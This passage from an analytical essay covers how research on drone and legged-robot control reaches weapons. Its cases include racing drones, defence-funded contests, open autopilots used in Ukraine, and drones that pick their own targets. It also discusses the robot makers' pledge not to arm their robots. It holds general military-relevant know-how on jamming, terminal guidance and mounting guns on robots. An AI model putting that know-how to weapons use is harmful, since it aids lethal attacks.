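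A policy trained only in this simulator flew the real drone poorly, so the team flew the drone around the actual track while a motion-capture system recorded its true position. The recordings showed that the simulator's errors about forces were mostly repeatable, and the team corrected them by looking up the most similar moments in the flight data. The errors in the drone's estimate of its own position were more random, so the team modelled them with Gaussian processes, which represent the spread of the errors as well as their average. They added both corrections to the simulator and trained the policy further.

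Swift's engineers measured the conditions in one hall and fitted the policy to them, whereas domain randomisation prepares a policy for a wide range of conditions. Kaufmann and colleagues say the errors depend on the environment, the drone, the track and the sensors. To fly as well somewhere else, Swift would have needed new measurements made there with motion capture. This made the trained system a poor candidate for misuse, though the method could still be useful to someone able to repeat the work.

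### Fifteen wins, and too much light

The races took place in June 2022 in a hangar at Dübendorf airport. The track had seven gates and a 75-metre lap, and the first drone to complete three laps won. The human pilots had a week to practise, and their drones matched Swift's in weight, shape and propulsion.

Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. That is 15 wins in 25. It also set the fastest time for a race, half a second ahead of Vanover's best. (The university's press release calls this the fastest lap, but the paper gives it as a race time.)

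These results show that Swift could compete with champions, but they are weaker evidence that it was better than them. If each race had been a coin toss, Swift would still have had about a 21% chance of winning at least 15 of the 25. It also had some physical advantages. It reacted to its sensors in 40 milliseconds, against an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it could measure its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground cannot feel. But its camera took 30 images a second, while the pilots' cameras took 120.

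Of Swift's ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and only two from being slower. Swift had no information about its opponent and always flew for the best expected time, whereas a human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash.

Swift was also less robust than the pilots. Its perception system relied on the track looking as it had during training, and it failed when, for example, the room was too bright. The pilots coped with such changes. They could also carry on after a crash if the drone still worked, which Swift had not learned to do.

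The lighting problem was a failure of perception. Even a good policy will steer badly if the software's estimate of the drone's position is wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues thought that training the gate detector and the error model in more varied conditions could make them robust to changes in lighting. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against relying on this kind of weakness, since later research often removes it.

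### Abu Dhabi without motion capture

In April 2025, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League and the Drone Champions League held a contest that removed several of Swift's advantages. They supplied identical drones, each with one forward-facing camera and an inertial measurement unit, and banned motion capture, even during preparation. Teams also could not measure the track precisely. *MonoRace* describes the system that a team from Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) used to win.

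The TU Delft drone had no motion capture, so it used the gates to estimate its position. A neural network marked the gates in each image, and the software compared them with where they should have appeared, given their known size and the drone's estimated position. Crashes often knocked the flexible camera mount out of line. To correct for this, the team flew the course with one of its safer controllers, then adjusted the assumed camera angle until the predicted and recorded gates matched. Position estimation could still work with 50% of the images corrupted.

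Bahnam and colleagues controlled their drone with a network of three 64-neuron layers, which sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. Engineers first developed this type of network for landing spacecraft. The team trained it with much stronger domain randomisation than *Agile Fall Recovery* used, varying most physical parameters by 40% or more. On the fastest run, the measured forces and motor speeds sometimes differed from the model's predictions by more than 30%, but the drone still finished.

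The team trained several controllers during the competition and found that the faster ones were less reliable. Its most reliable controller took about 23 seconds to fly two laps and succeeded in 38 of 43 flights. The fastest took 16.56 seconds. A racing team can reasonably choose the fastest controller for a final, while a courier would want the most reliable one. Simulation predicted finishing times well but crash rates less well, because the simulator did not accurately model vision errors. As with Swift, perception was harder to get right than control.

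TU Delft's drone knocked out three human world champions in a row. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, writes that no autonomous drone had defeated a human at an international contest before, because Swift's wins came in a controlled laboratory setting. The organisers' results give no finishing times for the three defeated pilots or for the drone in the final, so the other rounds are better evidence of its speed. The drone finished its semi-final in 16.59 seconds, and the best human time in the knockout rounds was 19.14 seconds. But at least two other autonomous drones failed to finish and lost to human pilots, so only one team had clearly overtaken the humans.

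The humans won the next season. In January 2026, Minchan Kim beat the drone of TII Racing, an Abu Dhabi team, in a best-of-nine final that Dajani (2026) describes in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. According to DroneLife, the final went to the last race, in which the drone hit a gate. TU Delft came third in the 2025 race between several autonomous drones because its system could not avoid collisions, but it won the top race of this kind in 2026.

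These systems still cope with only modest changes of track and airframe. MonoRace worked in a hall that the team had not been able to survey, which is an advance on Swift. The paper describes software that relies on a map of the gates, although Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that it had no preloaded map of the course. The randomisation made the controller tolerant of large errors in the model of one drone, but it did not produce a controller for drones of any size and shape. A user with a different drone would probably have to measure it and train again, although training a network this small should take little computing.

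### Lockheed Martin's contest and the Pentagon's money

AlphaPilot was open to anyone who could write the software. Huber reports in *Drone Olympiad Ready for Takeoff* that 424 teams from 81 countries applied and nine qualified, most of them from universities. The nine teams all used the same model of drone, which the Drone Racing League supplied, and competed for a million dollars. TU Delft won and Zurich came second. Both teams' drones took almost twice as long as a professional pilot to complete the course.

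The contest did not give Lockheed Martin the Zurich team's code. Davide Scaramuzza, who leads the Zurich laboratory, told Huber that the company would have to license it under the contract. He said he did not expect this to happen, because Lockheed Martin had far more staff than he did. He thought the company wanted to attract talent and perhaps find partners, and that the races were also good marketing. His own interest was in the research, which he said could help rescue drones navigate dark, tight spaces without satellite positioning.

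The laboratory also received money from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for speculative research. Scaramuzza said in Swissinfo's *Swiss army uses drone technology. Should we worry?* that the projects ran from 2015 to 2018, were not classified and did not involve supplying military software. They supported the laboratory's earlier work on autonomous drones but did not pay for Swift's races, which took place four years after they ended.

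Scaramuzza defended the grants as "innovation accelerators". He said the same advances would come more slowly without them, and that the whole world can benefit because the results are public. Stuart Parkinson of Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British group that campaigns on ethics in science, replied that armies now gain much more from such exchanges than civilians do, because converting military technology to civilian use takes a lot of work.

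Parkinson's point does not fit this case very well, since the Zurich research was civilian in form from the start and nobody had to convert it. The problem with Scaramuzza's defence is that if the money brought the rescue drones forward, it presumably also brought forward any military uses of the same results. Open publication ensures that DARPA is not the only beneficiary, but the agency can still influence which problems researchers work on. Swissinfo reports, for example, that DARPA encouraged the development of driverless cars through research competitions and now uses the technology to improve military vehicles.

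### Anduril's AI Grand Prix

Anduril, a US defence company that makes autonomous systems, founded the AI Grand Prix with partners including the Drone Champions League and the drone manufacturer Neros. The best teams share half a million dollars, and one member of the winning team gets a job at Anduril.

To take the job, the winner must be at least 18 and may need a US security clearance, according to the AI Grand Prix's *Official Rules*. Someone who is not a "U.S. Person" can get an offer only if Anduril has a business-critical vacancy in that person's country. If nobody takes the job, each member of the winning team receives another 10,000 dollars. The best university competitors at the physical qualifier will also be screened for internships and entry-level jobs, according to the contest's website. Everyone who enters irrevocably agrees to let the sponsor's recruiters contact them.

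Under the contest rules, teams keep ownership of their algorithms and source code. Anduril and the other founding partners may use them only to run, monitor and judge the competition, and only until the team leaves the competition or the season ends. They may not copy them into systems that the competition does not need. So, as with AlphaPilot, the arms company has no right to put an entrant's software into a weapon. It can still learn which approaches work and who is good at them, and hire those people, which is a more important route to military use than ownership of the code.

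The contest is close to military business in two other ways. Russian citizens may not compete or watch, which the organisers attribute to US security and trade restrictions. Neros, which supplies the contest's identical racing drones, was one of the two highest scorers in a Pentagon competition to find makers of good, cheap drones, as Terrill (2026) reported in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition*. If Neros's racing and military drones are similar, a controller tuned for one would need less work to fly the other.

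The contest's races are held indoors with consistent lighting, and the simulated rounds had no wind, so a winning controller need not be robust to weather. But the drone has only a single camera and no position data, and it must find gates without knowing their exact locations. A drone that has lost its satellite signal faces a similar problem, as does a rescue drone in a collapsed building.

About 3,000 teams entered. AI of Sauron, a team of Georgia Tech graduate students and alumni, did well in the simulated rounds and came seventh, according to Troha (2026) in *Woodruff School Team Ranks Among Top 10 of AI Drone Competition*. The team formed in June 2026 and at first worked on the contest at weekends. "We're just doing it for fun," one member said. They drew on existing research and on what had worked in earlier drone competitions, and used classical control instead of RL because they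 thought it would be safer on a real drone.

Fifteen teams went on to fly real drones in California in September, and ten qualified for the final in Ohio. Brejlová, in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, describes two very different strategies in California. A team from Kazakhstan sent its drone off at full speed, and it crashed into the frame of the first gate. The Czech team Remānguys had its drone find one gate, fly carefully through it and only then look for the next. One of the team's founders compared this to a robot vacuum cleaner. The team came ninth and qualified. Reliability mattered even in a race, because each team had only four drones to break.

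The founders of Remānguys came to drones from video-game streaming. They had been working on sending video over long distances with very little delay, realised that drone pilots at the front needed the same thing, and then decided that it would be better still to do without the pilot. They are one team among thousands, and the Georgia Tech students had no such purpose, but at least one of the ten finalists had been thinking about war before entering a race.

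Anduril planned the final for November 2026, according to the AI Grand Prix website. No result appears to have been published as of early December.

### "They use similar algorithms"

Scaramuzza has been unusually open about the military uses of his field. In November 2021, he and seven other Swiss researchers wrote to Switzerland's foreign minister, asking him to help ensure that algorithms never decide matters of human life and death. He later discussed his work in Swissinfo's *Swiss researchers warn about autonomous weapons*, an investigation first published in January 2023.

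The investigation opens with a promotional video for Lanius, an attack drone made by the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems. Lanius can navigate by itself, fly through narrow gaps in buildings and recognise human targets, but a person must approve the attack. A video from Scaramuzza's university shows a drone darting through a forest, between buildings and through a window. Asked about the connection, Scaramuzza answered, "They use similar algorithms." He said that he and his team were shocked when they saw Elbit's video.

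He also said his laboratory had no contact with Elbit and had transferred no technology to it. He said the US military had received no software from him, only the project's results shortly before he published them, and Lockheed Martin had received no code. "I condemn any military application of our technology," he said. But he granted that the technology could spread indirectly, because anyone can read the laboratory's papers and people who leave it take their knowledge with them, sometimes to arms companies.

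Condemning military applications while accepting money from DARPA is consistent if what matters is who can use the results and whether any of them are secret, but the two are harder to reconcile if what matters is the funder's reason for paying. Scaramuzza's statements suggest that he takes the first view. The facts he cites that are relevant to it, that there was no classified work and that no code was handed over, come from his own account. The university confirmed to Swissinfo only that it checks joint projects with companies and that dual-use goods need official permission.

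The similarity between the algorithms is good evidence that the two groups were solving the same problem. A drone that can fly indoors without satellite positioning is useful both to rescue teams and to soldiers clearing a building. Researchers in this area can therefore easily foresee military use, and Scaramuzza clearly does. The similarity also means that keeping the code private did not keep the capability out of weapons.

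The similarity is much weaker evidence that Elbit learned anything from Zurich. Both groups may have drawn on older research, or Elbit's engineers may have arrived at the same solution themselves. A number of companies were already using visual-inertial odometry in 2019, according to Huber, and Kalman filters are far older than either drone. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that Elbit relied on the Zurich work. If it did, similar algorithms are, say, 95% likely. If it did not, they are still perhaps 80% likely, because the methods are so common. The similarity should then raise that person's estimate to only about 23%. Shared code, a patent citation or an engineer who had moved from one to the other would be much stronger evidence.

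"Similar" is also vague. In the same interview, Scaramuzza defended his research by saying that "the same algorithms" had been used in breast cancer screening. This may be true of the image-recognition networks, but not of the flight controller, which screening doesn't need. If systems that different can count as using the same algorithms, the similarity between Zurich's drones and Elbit's could range from a shared type of neural network to a nearly identical design.

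Swift itself cannot have been the source either, because Elbit's video was already public in January 2023 and the Swift paper came out that August. Any influence would have come from the laboratory's earlier work on visual navigation, which goes back to 2009. Swift's detector of square racing gates would also be little help in recognising people, which is Lanius's most alarming ability.

Even if Elbit read the Zurich papers, it might have built Lanius just as quickly without them. Scaramuzza said that Lockheed Martin had far more people than he did, and the same is presumably true of Elbit. Elbit would then fall outside Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", because it would be too capable to gain much from a university's publications.

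This affects how much Scaramuzza's remedy would help. He opposes censorship, but suggests that researchers can withhold parts of their code or release it only under licence, which he says some already do for ethical or commercial reasons. This would hardly affect Elbit. A group with only a few engineers would lose more, because it would have to write and debug the missing parts itself. How long that would take depends on the engineers. The Georgia Tech team wrote its own implementation and reached the top ten of 3,000 within a few months of forming, though it had a ready-made simulator and had not yet worked with a real drone.

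## Armed small drones and open research

Ukraine built about two million drones in 2024, and more than 1.5 million of them were FPV drones, the kind that racing pilots fly. The figures come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. The report draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

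The war provides better evidence of what weapons developers take from open research than the similarity between Zurich's drones and Elbit's does, because investigators have taken apart wrecked drones and manufacturers have described their products. However, most of the evidence comes from people who make the weapons, use them or are attacked with them.

### Why jamming created a demand for autonomy

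An FPV pilot needs video from the drone and a way to send commands back, usually by radio. Jammers drown out both signals with noise. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot often loses contact with the drone just before it reaches its target. Ukrainian jamming frequently interferes with Ukraine's own drones, according to the commander of the country's drone forces. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and a delay of two or three seconds makes a moving vehicle very hard to hit.

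One remedy is to send the signals through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. Another is terminal guidance, in which the pilot selects a target on the screen while the link still works, and software on the drone then follows it in the camera image and steers towards it. If the pilot selects the target before the drone enters the jammer's range, losing the link no longer matters much.

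Camera-based navigation helps earlier in the flight if jamming has cut off satellite positioning. Some long-range drones compare the view below with stored satellite and terrain data to work out where they are. Others use visual-inertial odometry, the technique that Swift used to estimate its own movement. The American manufacturer Skydio told CSIS that its version once worked only below 30 metres, because the camera could not pick out enough features on the ground from higher up. Skydio raised the limit to 300 metres using conventional geometric methods and its own flight data.

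A jammed drone can stay level because its flight controller is on board and reads its own gyroscope, but its operator can no longer see the target or steer. In the hypothetical weapons project discussed earlier, flying without a link counted as part of control. In these drones, it is mostly a perception problem, and the remaining control task, steering towards a point in an image, is fairly ordinary.

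### Hit rates with and without terminal guidance

The published hit rates all come from Bondar's interviews.

| Drones | Missions that succeed |
| --- | --- |
| Most small, cheap FPV drones | 10–15% |
| FPV drones with highly skilled pilots | 30–50% |
| Drones without autonomous navigation, in the comparison with guided ones | 10–20% |
| Drones with autonomous navigation | 70–80% |

Front-line operators supplied the first two estimates. Bondar reports that interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on the other two. The estimates don't come from a trial, and some of the companies sell guidance modules. Bondar also reports that guided drones need one or two attempts per target and unguided ones need eight or nine, but this only weakly supports the estimates. A drone that hits 12% of the time needs about eight attempts on average, so the attempt counts may be the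 hit rates restated.

The comparison may also overstate the benefit of guidance, because the software takes over only after the pilot has reached the area and found a target. If half of all drones are lost before then and 75% of the rest hit their targets using guidance, the success rate is 75% counted from target selection but only 37.5% counted from launch. Bondar does not specify which count her interviewees used. "Success" is also imprecise, since current systems will probably hit a tank but not necessarily at its weakest point.

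Even so, the improvement is probably large. Guidance removes several known causes of failure, and armies have been keen to buy it. Breaking Defense (2025) reports Bondar's estimate that Ukraine wanted at least half the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, up from 0.5% in 2024. It adds that this would mean "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power", but that figure is hard to reproduce. If half of the drones became four times as likely to hit and the total stayed the same, hits would rise by a factor of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 4 = 2.5$.

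The hit rates suggest that flight control was not the main problem. Skilled pilots do roughly three times as well as most others with the same general kind of drone, so the average pilot was not using everything the controller could do. Guidance makes up for missing skill, and soldiers can learn to use autonomous features in half an hour to a day. Once a drone hits 75% of the time, even a perfect flight controller could raise its hit rate by at most a third.

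Robust control still matters to some degree. Bondar lists harsh weather among the pilots' difficulties and gusts among the disturbances that guidance software must correct. An operator of the Lyutyi, a long-range attack drone, told her that it has to approach its target against the wind. Hit rates also leave out flights cancelled because of bad weather, where a better gust controller would probably make the most difference.

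### Betaflight and ArduPilot

Betaflight is free software that hobbyists wrote for small quadcopters. It runs on the flight controller, a circuit board that turns the pilot's commands into motor speeds. At its core is a PID controller, which compares the rate of rotation that the pilot has asked for with the rate that the gyroscope measures. In textbook form, the correction is

$$u(t) = K_P\, e(t) + K_I \int_0^t e(\tau)\, d\tau + K_D \frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

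where $e$ is the difference between the two rates. The first term responds to the present error, the second to errors that have accumulated and the third to how fast the error is changing. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each response. Engineers were analysing controllers like this for steering ships in the 1920s, so the method was in every textbook long before anyone put it on a quadcopter.

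Righetti and Boulanin report that Ukrainian manufacturers widely use Betaflight in attack drones. According to an article from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, an overwhelming majority of the drones on both sides rely on open-source software such as Betaflight and ELRS, which runs the radio link. The article also describes how Russian developers modified the software to withstand Ukrainian jamming. Because the code was open, they could do this without a contract with the people who wrote it.

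Hardware was harder to get than Betaflight, which anyone can copy. Chinese manufacturers restricted exports of some components to Ukraine, and the Ukrainian drone maker Wild Hornets began producing its own flight-controller boards, according to the Odessa Journal. Increased production cut the price of its FPV drones from $400 to $350.

ArduPilot, another free autopilot, can follow a planned route without a pilot. Ukraine used it in June 2025 to attack Russian air bases with more than 100 FPV drones that agents had smuggled into Russia in trucks. According to Ukrainian reports, the attack destroyed or damaged 41 aircraft. It's FOSS's *This Open Source Software Was Used in Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia* reports that videos of the operation show ArduPilot setting the flight paths and managing navigation. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* adds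 that ArduPilot had been used this way before.

Chris Anderson, one of ArduPilot's founders, commented below footage of the attack, "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy," according to TelecomLive's *Ukraine's drone attack on Russia used open-source software*. The software's licence gave him no say in this use. An interviewee in OpenUK's *Open source drone warfare and vibe coding on the battlefield* (2025) pointed out that Russia could equally use ArduPilot, and that the open-source community leaves questions about such use to lawmakers.

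It is hard to say how much either project sped up the development of the war's drones. If Betaflight had not existed, manufacturers could have adapted ArduPilot or another free autopilot, so the contribution of any single project may be small. Without any free autopilot, each manufacturer would have had to write and debug its own flight software, and small workshops would have struggled. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to judge a whole strand of work fits this case well. But this strand supplied mature, tested code for a well-understood control problem, and the manufacturers did not need a recent advance in robustness.

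### From PX4 to Auterion

PX4 is the most direct link between a university and a weapon. The open-source autopilot grew out of a student project that Lorenz Meier started at ETH Zurich, a different university from the one that built Swift. Meier later co-founded Auterion, a US-German company whose products build on PX4, and became its chief executive.

In July 2025, Auterion announced that it would deliver 33,000 "strike kits" to Ukraine under a $50 million Pentagon contract. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion to deliver 33,000 AI drone strike kits to Ukraine*, Meier said the company had "previously shipped thousands of our AI strike systems to Ukraine" and that the new deliveries would increase this support more than tenfold. SOFX's *Auterion Lands $50M US Contract to Supply Skynode Drone Kits to Ukraine* (2025) reports that the figures appeared in both the Financial Times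 and a company press release. Militarnyi's *Ukraine to Receive 33,000 AI-Based Guidance Modules for Drones* gives the deadline as the end of 2025 and reports that Ukrainian combat drones were already using Auterion's software.

The numbers are consistent, since a tenth of 33,000 is 3,300, or "thousands". But they all come from Auterion, and neither government appears to have confirmed publicly that the 33,000 kits arrived. The announcement establishes that there was a contract, while the evidence for the earlier shipments is the company's own statement. No public information shows how many kits have flown or how often they hit their targets.

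The kit's main component, Skynode S, is a small computer with a camera and a radio. DroneXL (2025) reports that it enables drones to detect, track and follow moving targets. It also calls the converted drones fully autonomous, but these abilities don't establish that, because a drone can track a target that a person picked. The open autopilot, PX4, is separate from the weapon function. PX4 flies both survey drones and armed ones, and Auterion added the strike software as a military supplier.

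Ukraine could also get terminal guidance from a domestic company, The Fourth Law, which told CSIS that its module costs $50 to $100 and was already in serial production with dozens of drone manufacturers. The Pentagon contract works out at about $1,500 a kit, roughly four times the price of a Wild Hornets FPV drone. The two products may differ a lot in quality, and the Pentagon's price may cover more than hardware. Still, Ukraine probably did not need PX4 or Auterion to get the same basic function.

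Auterion's sales are not misuse in the sense used here, because Meier, who started PX4, is selling the military product on purpose. Reviewers of his student work might have identified a possible military use, but they could hardly have predicted that he would pursue it himself. If someone else had armed the code without his knowledge, the case would look more like the one Heckman feared.

### What the Islamic State could do without better control

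The Islamic State used armed drones long before terminal guidance became common in Ukraine. During the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, its fighters dropped small munitions from consumer quadcopters. Righetti and Boulanin write that such groups have misused commercial drones and open-source software for almost a decade, to attack people and to get around no-fly zones. They name "QGround", presumably QGroundControl, a flight planning and monitoring program from the same Zurich project as PX4.

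The Islamic State's drone attacks depended on cheap hardware. Human pilots flew the drones using cameras, and their targets were often people or vehicles that were not moving much. The attacks did not draw on reinforcement learning or on work with autonomous racing drones, which in 2016 still flew slower than people walk.

However, that hardware already came with good control software. A quadcopter is unstable, and nobody could fly one by setting four motor speeds by hand. The manufacturer's software kept it level and held its position, so a fighter with little training could hover it over a target. Decades of earlier control research therefore helped the Islamic State through a consumer product. Manufacturers can also program their drones to refuse to enter restricted airspace, but a user who replaces the manufacturer's software with open software may escape the restriction.

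If a university had withheld its papers in 2015, none of this would have changed. Restrictions on customers or the drones themselves would have been more likely to make a difference, though the group's use of open software suggests that some of them would have failed.

### Drones that choose their own targets

As of late 2026, both sides in Ukraine have tested drones that choose their own targets, but neither is known to use them on a large scale. The AI in wide use steers a drone to a target that a person has already selected.

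Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, said at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy that ten fully autonomous quadcopters had gone to the front in 2024 with instructions to attack whatever they found. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* first reported the test in June 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, operators who inspected the area afterwards with piloted drones concluded that the victims were "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The account depends heavily on Kokhanovskyy, who sells drone technology. Bondar, who wrote in March 2025 that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield, may not have known about the test.

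In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (New York Times, 2026), Andrew Kramer reports that Ukraine had tested a later weapon in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea. This drone has no radio link to a pilot and chooses its own targets. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, described it to Kramer and said that it was not in mass production.

The best-known Russian case became public through a New York Times investigation of 24 August 2026, also by Kramer. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), an opinion article from 17 September, and Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) both take their facts from that investigation, so they don't independently confirm it.

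*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) describes an attack in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. Operators had programmed a Molniya, a small drone that looks like a model aeroplane, to fly to a petrol station. According to Ukrainian officers and the experts who examined the wreckage, once the drone arrived it selected its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men.

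The evidence is of uneven strength:

- Three people died in the attack, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that two other Russian drones recovered in the city contained its Jetson Orin computer.
- Investigators found no antennas for a pilot's signals. The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation. This is good evidence that nobody was steering.
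- Ukrainian officials say they read unencrypted files on the computer, which held images of the terrain and code for recognising certain kinds of target.

Only the last point shows that the drone could choose a target. A drone with no antenna might be flying to fixed coordinates, and a Jetson might be there only to compare the ground with stored images. The officials may well be right about the code, but no outside group appears to have published an analysis of it. Meduza also notes that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. It is well established that Russia was sending pilotless drones with onboard computers into Zaporizhzhia, and one of them probably selected its own target and killed civilians, though this second claim rests on the investigators' word.

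Bondar called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Which weapon counts as the first of its kind depends on the definition. Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli (2026), in *AI*, point out that the broad definition in UN discussions also covers the Mark 60 CAPTOR, an American mine from 1979 that fired a torpedo when its sensors detected a submarine. The newer systems differ because they use software to classify camera images.

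According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone crashed when it failed to manoeuvre around a building near the petrol station. The controller may have turned the drone too slowly, or the drone may not have detected the wall, which would be a failure of perception rather than control. Greater reliability would not clearly have saved anyone, because a drone that got past the building might have blown up propane tanks at the station. The argument that robustness prevents accidents is weak when the intended target is civilian.

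### Where the parts came from

Sorting the components by origin takes some judgement. Hobbyists wrote Betaflight and ArduPilot, so neither is academic research, but both belong with published work because anyone can read and change the code. Terminal guidance combines open software with private development, so its parts are listed under both.

| Origin | Components |
| --- | --- |
| Published research and open code | Betaflight, ArduPilot and PX4; open computer-vision software and existing image-recognition models; general methods of visual navigation |
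| Armed forces and their suppliers | Labelled images of military equipment; target-tracking and guidance software from companies such as Auterion and The Fourth Law; Russian changes to open software against jamming; the reported target-selection code |
| Bought off the shelf | Consumer camera drones such as the Mavic; cameras and many flight-controller boards; Nvidia's small computers |

The off-the-shelf parts have proved hard to keep from an enemy. Nvidia says that it does not sell its Jetson Orin computer in Russia but that resellers offer it widely. According to The Insider, Ukrainian intelligence found one in a Russian cruise missile with markings from March 2025, well after Western export restrictions began. The German company Quantum Systems uses the same kind of computer in the reconnaissance drones it supplies to Ukraine.

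Labelling the images took the most war-specific work, as Verbruggen would have predicted. Early in the invasion, a team of Ukrainian volunteers began labelling footage of Russian vehicles from roadside cameras. When the front stabilised, models trained on that footage became less useful, and the team, by then part of the defence ministry, had to build a new collection from drone video. The team now lets approved companies train models on selected parts of the collection. Decoys and camouflage keep changing, so the models need frequent retraining. Research that made image recognition generalise better would therefore reduce how often weapons makers have to label new footage and retrain their models.

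None of these accounts describes a learned flight controller like Swift's. A supplier's encrypted software could contain one, but the reported performance does not require it. A controller's ability to work across airframes might be more valuable. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company that sells a targeting module, told CSIS that fitting the module to a new type of drone involves manual adjustment and can take several weeks to a month. A published controller that worked on many airframes without retuning could shorten that wait, for ZIR's customers and for anyone fitting a rescue camera to an unfamiliar drone.

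## Legged robots and the pledge not to arm them

Research on control has changed legged robots more than it has changed drones. The makers of Ukraine's attack drones could download a flight controller that already worked, but for a long time builders of legged robots had nothing comparable. A legged robot falls over unless it keeps putting its feet in the right places, and until recently few could do that outside a laboratory or a factory. In October 2022, six organisations that had benefited from this research promised not to arm the resulting robots.

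### From prepared floors to rubble

*Learning-based legged locomotion: state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes Learning Locomotion, a DARPA programme that ended in 2009. Six teams wrote software for the same small robot, LittleDog, and four completed the rough-terrain challenge. Learning made up only a small part of the software. Most teams relied on conventional planning and optimisation, which usually use a simplified model of the robot and work poorly when a foot slips or the ground gives way.

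In the past decade, researchers began to train neural networks in simulation instead, varying the simulated conditions (domain randomisation) so that the networks could handle unexpected ones. Frey and colleagues report that this greatly improved robustness, first in quadrupeds. Most of the finalist teams in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, an underground exploration contest held from 2019 to 2021, used quadrupeds. The same core algorithms now control humanoids, though humanoids are harder to balance on rough ground than quadrupeds.

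Armies wanted legged robots before the robots worked well. Boston Dynamics developed BigDog and LS3 in the late 2000s to carry soldiers' loads. Frey and colleagues call military applications one of the clearest routes to market today. They also point out that radio links fail in both combat and underground exploration, so the robot has to make more decisions by itself.

A robust walking controller also makes a robot easier to arm, because it can handle a rifle's weight and recoil as it would any other load and push. A 4-gram bullet that leaves the barrel at 900 metres per second carries a momentum of 3.6 kg·m/s, enough to set a 20-kilogram robot moving backwards at about 0.18 metres per second, or somewhat faster counting the propellant gas. Engineers often train walking robots with random loads and shoves, and someone who later mounts a gun on the robot benefits from that training without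 needing the engineers' cooperation.

### What the six organisations promised

Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published their open letter on 6 October 2022. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) quotes Robert Playter, Boston Dynamics' chief executive, who was worried about individuals trying to attach weapons to robots they had bought. He also said the public would not accept the technology unless people could trust it. So the signatories had a commercial as well as a moral reason for the pledge, and they said so in the letter.

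The full text is available as ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*. Nearly every promise in it has a limit.

| What the signatories promised | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| Not to weaponise their robots | Covers only "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" |
| Not to weaponise the software they develop for advanced robotics | Does not stop other people from doing so with software that is already public |
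| Not to support others in doing so | Leaves "support" undefined |
| To review what customers intend to do with the robots | Only "when possible" |
| To explore technical features that could reduce the risk | No deadline, and no promise to adopt any |

The letter does not provide for inspections or penalties. The signatories list the invasion of civil rights among the possible misuses of their robots, but their pledge covers only weapons, so using an unarmed robot to spy on people does not break it.

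The companies also wrote that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that states use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. Ventresca (2022), in *6 robot makers just promised not to weaponize their tech*, took this to mean that the companies still saw a use for weaponised robots, but not in private hands. It could also mean, more narrowly, that they were not criticising missiles, tanks and other weapons that armies already had. The narrower reading fits the text better, because the promise contains no exception for government customers, so a signatory that mounted a gun on its robot dog for an army would still be breaking it.

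According to Ventresca, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots pointed out that the pledge does not rule out working with armed forces and seems to apply only to general-purpose robots. On that reading, it does not cover robots designed as weapons from the start. The campaign had earlier drawn attention to Boston Dynamics' owner, Hyundai, which develops tanks and unmanned weapon systems through another subsidiary, Hyundai Rotem.

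Sales terms can make a pledge enforceable. According to Swissinfo, ANYbotics forbids armed military use of its robots by contract, so it could sue a customer who broke the rule. A maker can also refuse to provide the repairs and updates that a robot needs. But a contract binds only the customer who signed it, so it does little to prevent the arming of a robot that has been resold or captured.

Open Robotics was in a weaker position because it gives away the software it develops, ROS, an open toolkit that now also supports military robots. In Robohub's *General purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022), the organisation admits that its permissive licences make it "difficult, if not impossible" to keep its software out of weapons. It could promise only not to contribute its own expertise or labour, so for published software the pledge limits the developers' future work but not the use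 of existing code.

### Ghost Robotics never signed

Ghost Robotics, an American maker of robot dogs, did not sign the letter. It had presented one carrying a sniper rifle the year before, in 2021. Jiren Parikh, then its chief executive, said the company would not dictate to government customers how they used its robots, though it sold only to the United States and allied governments.

Ghost Robotics thus screened its customers by nationality, while the signatories promised to ask what customers wanted the robots for. Parikh's policy could be enough for someone who thinks allied armies may legitimately use armed robots, but someone who objects to armed robots as such will see no safeguard in it. The policy is easier to apply than the pledge, since a company can more easily check whether a buyer is a government than what the buyer intends.

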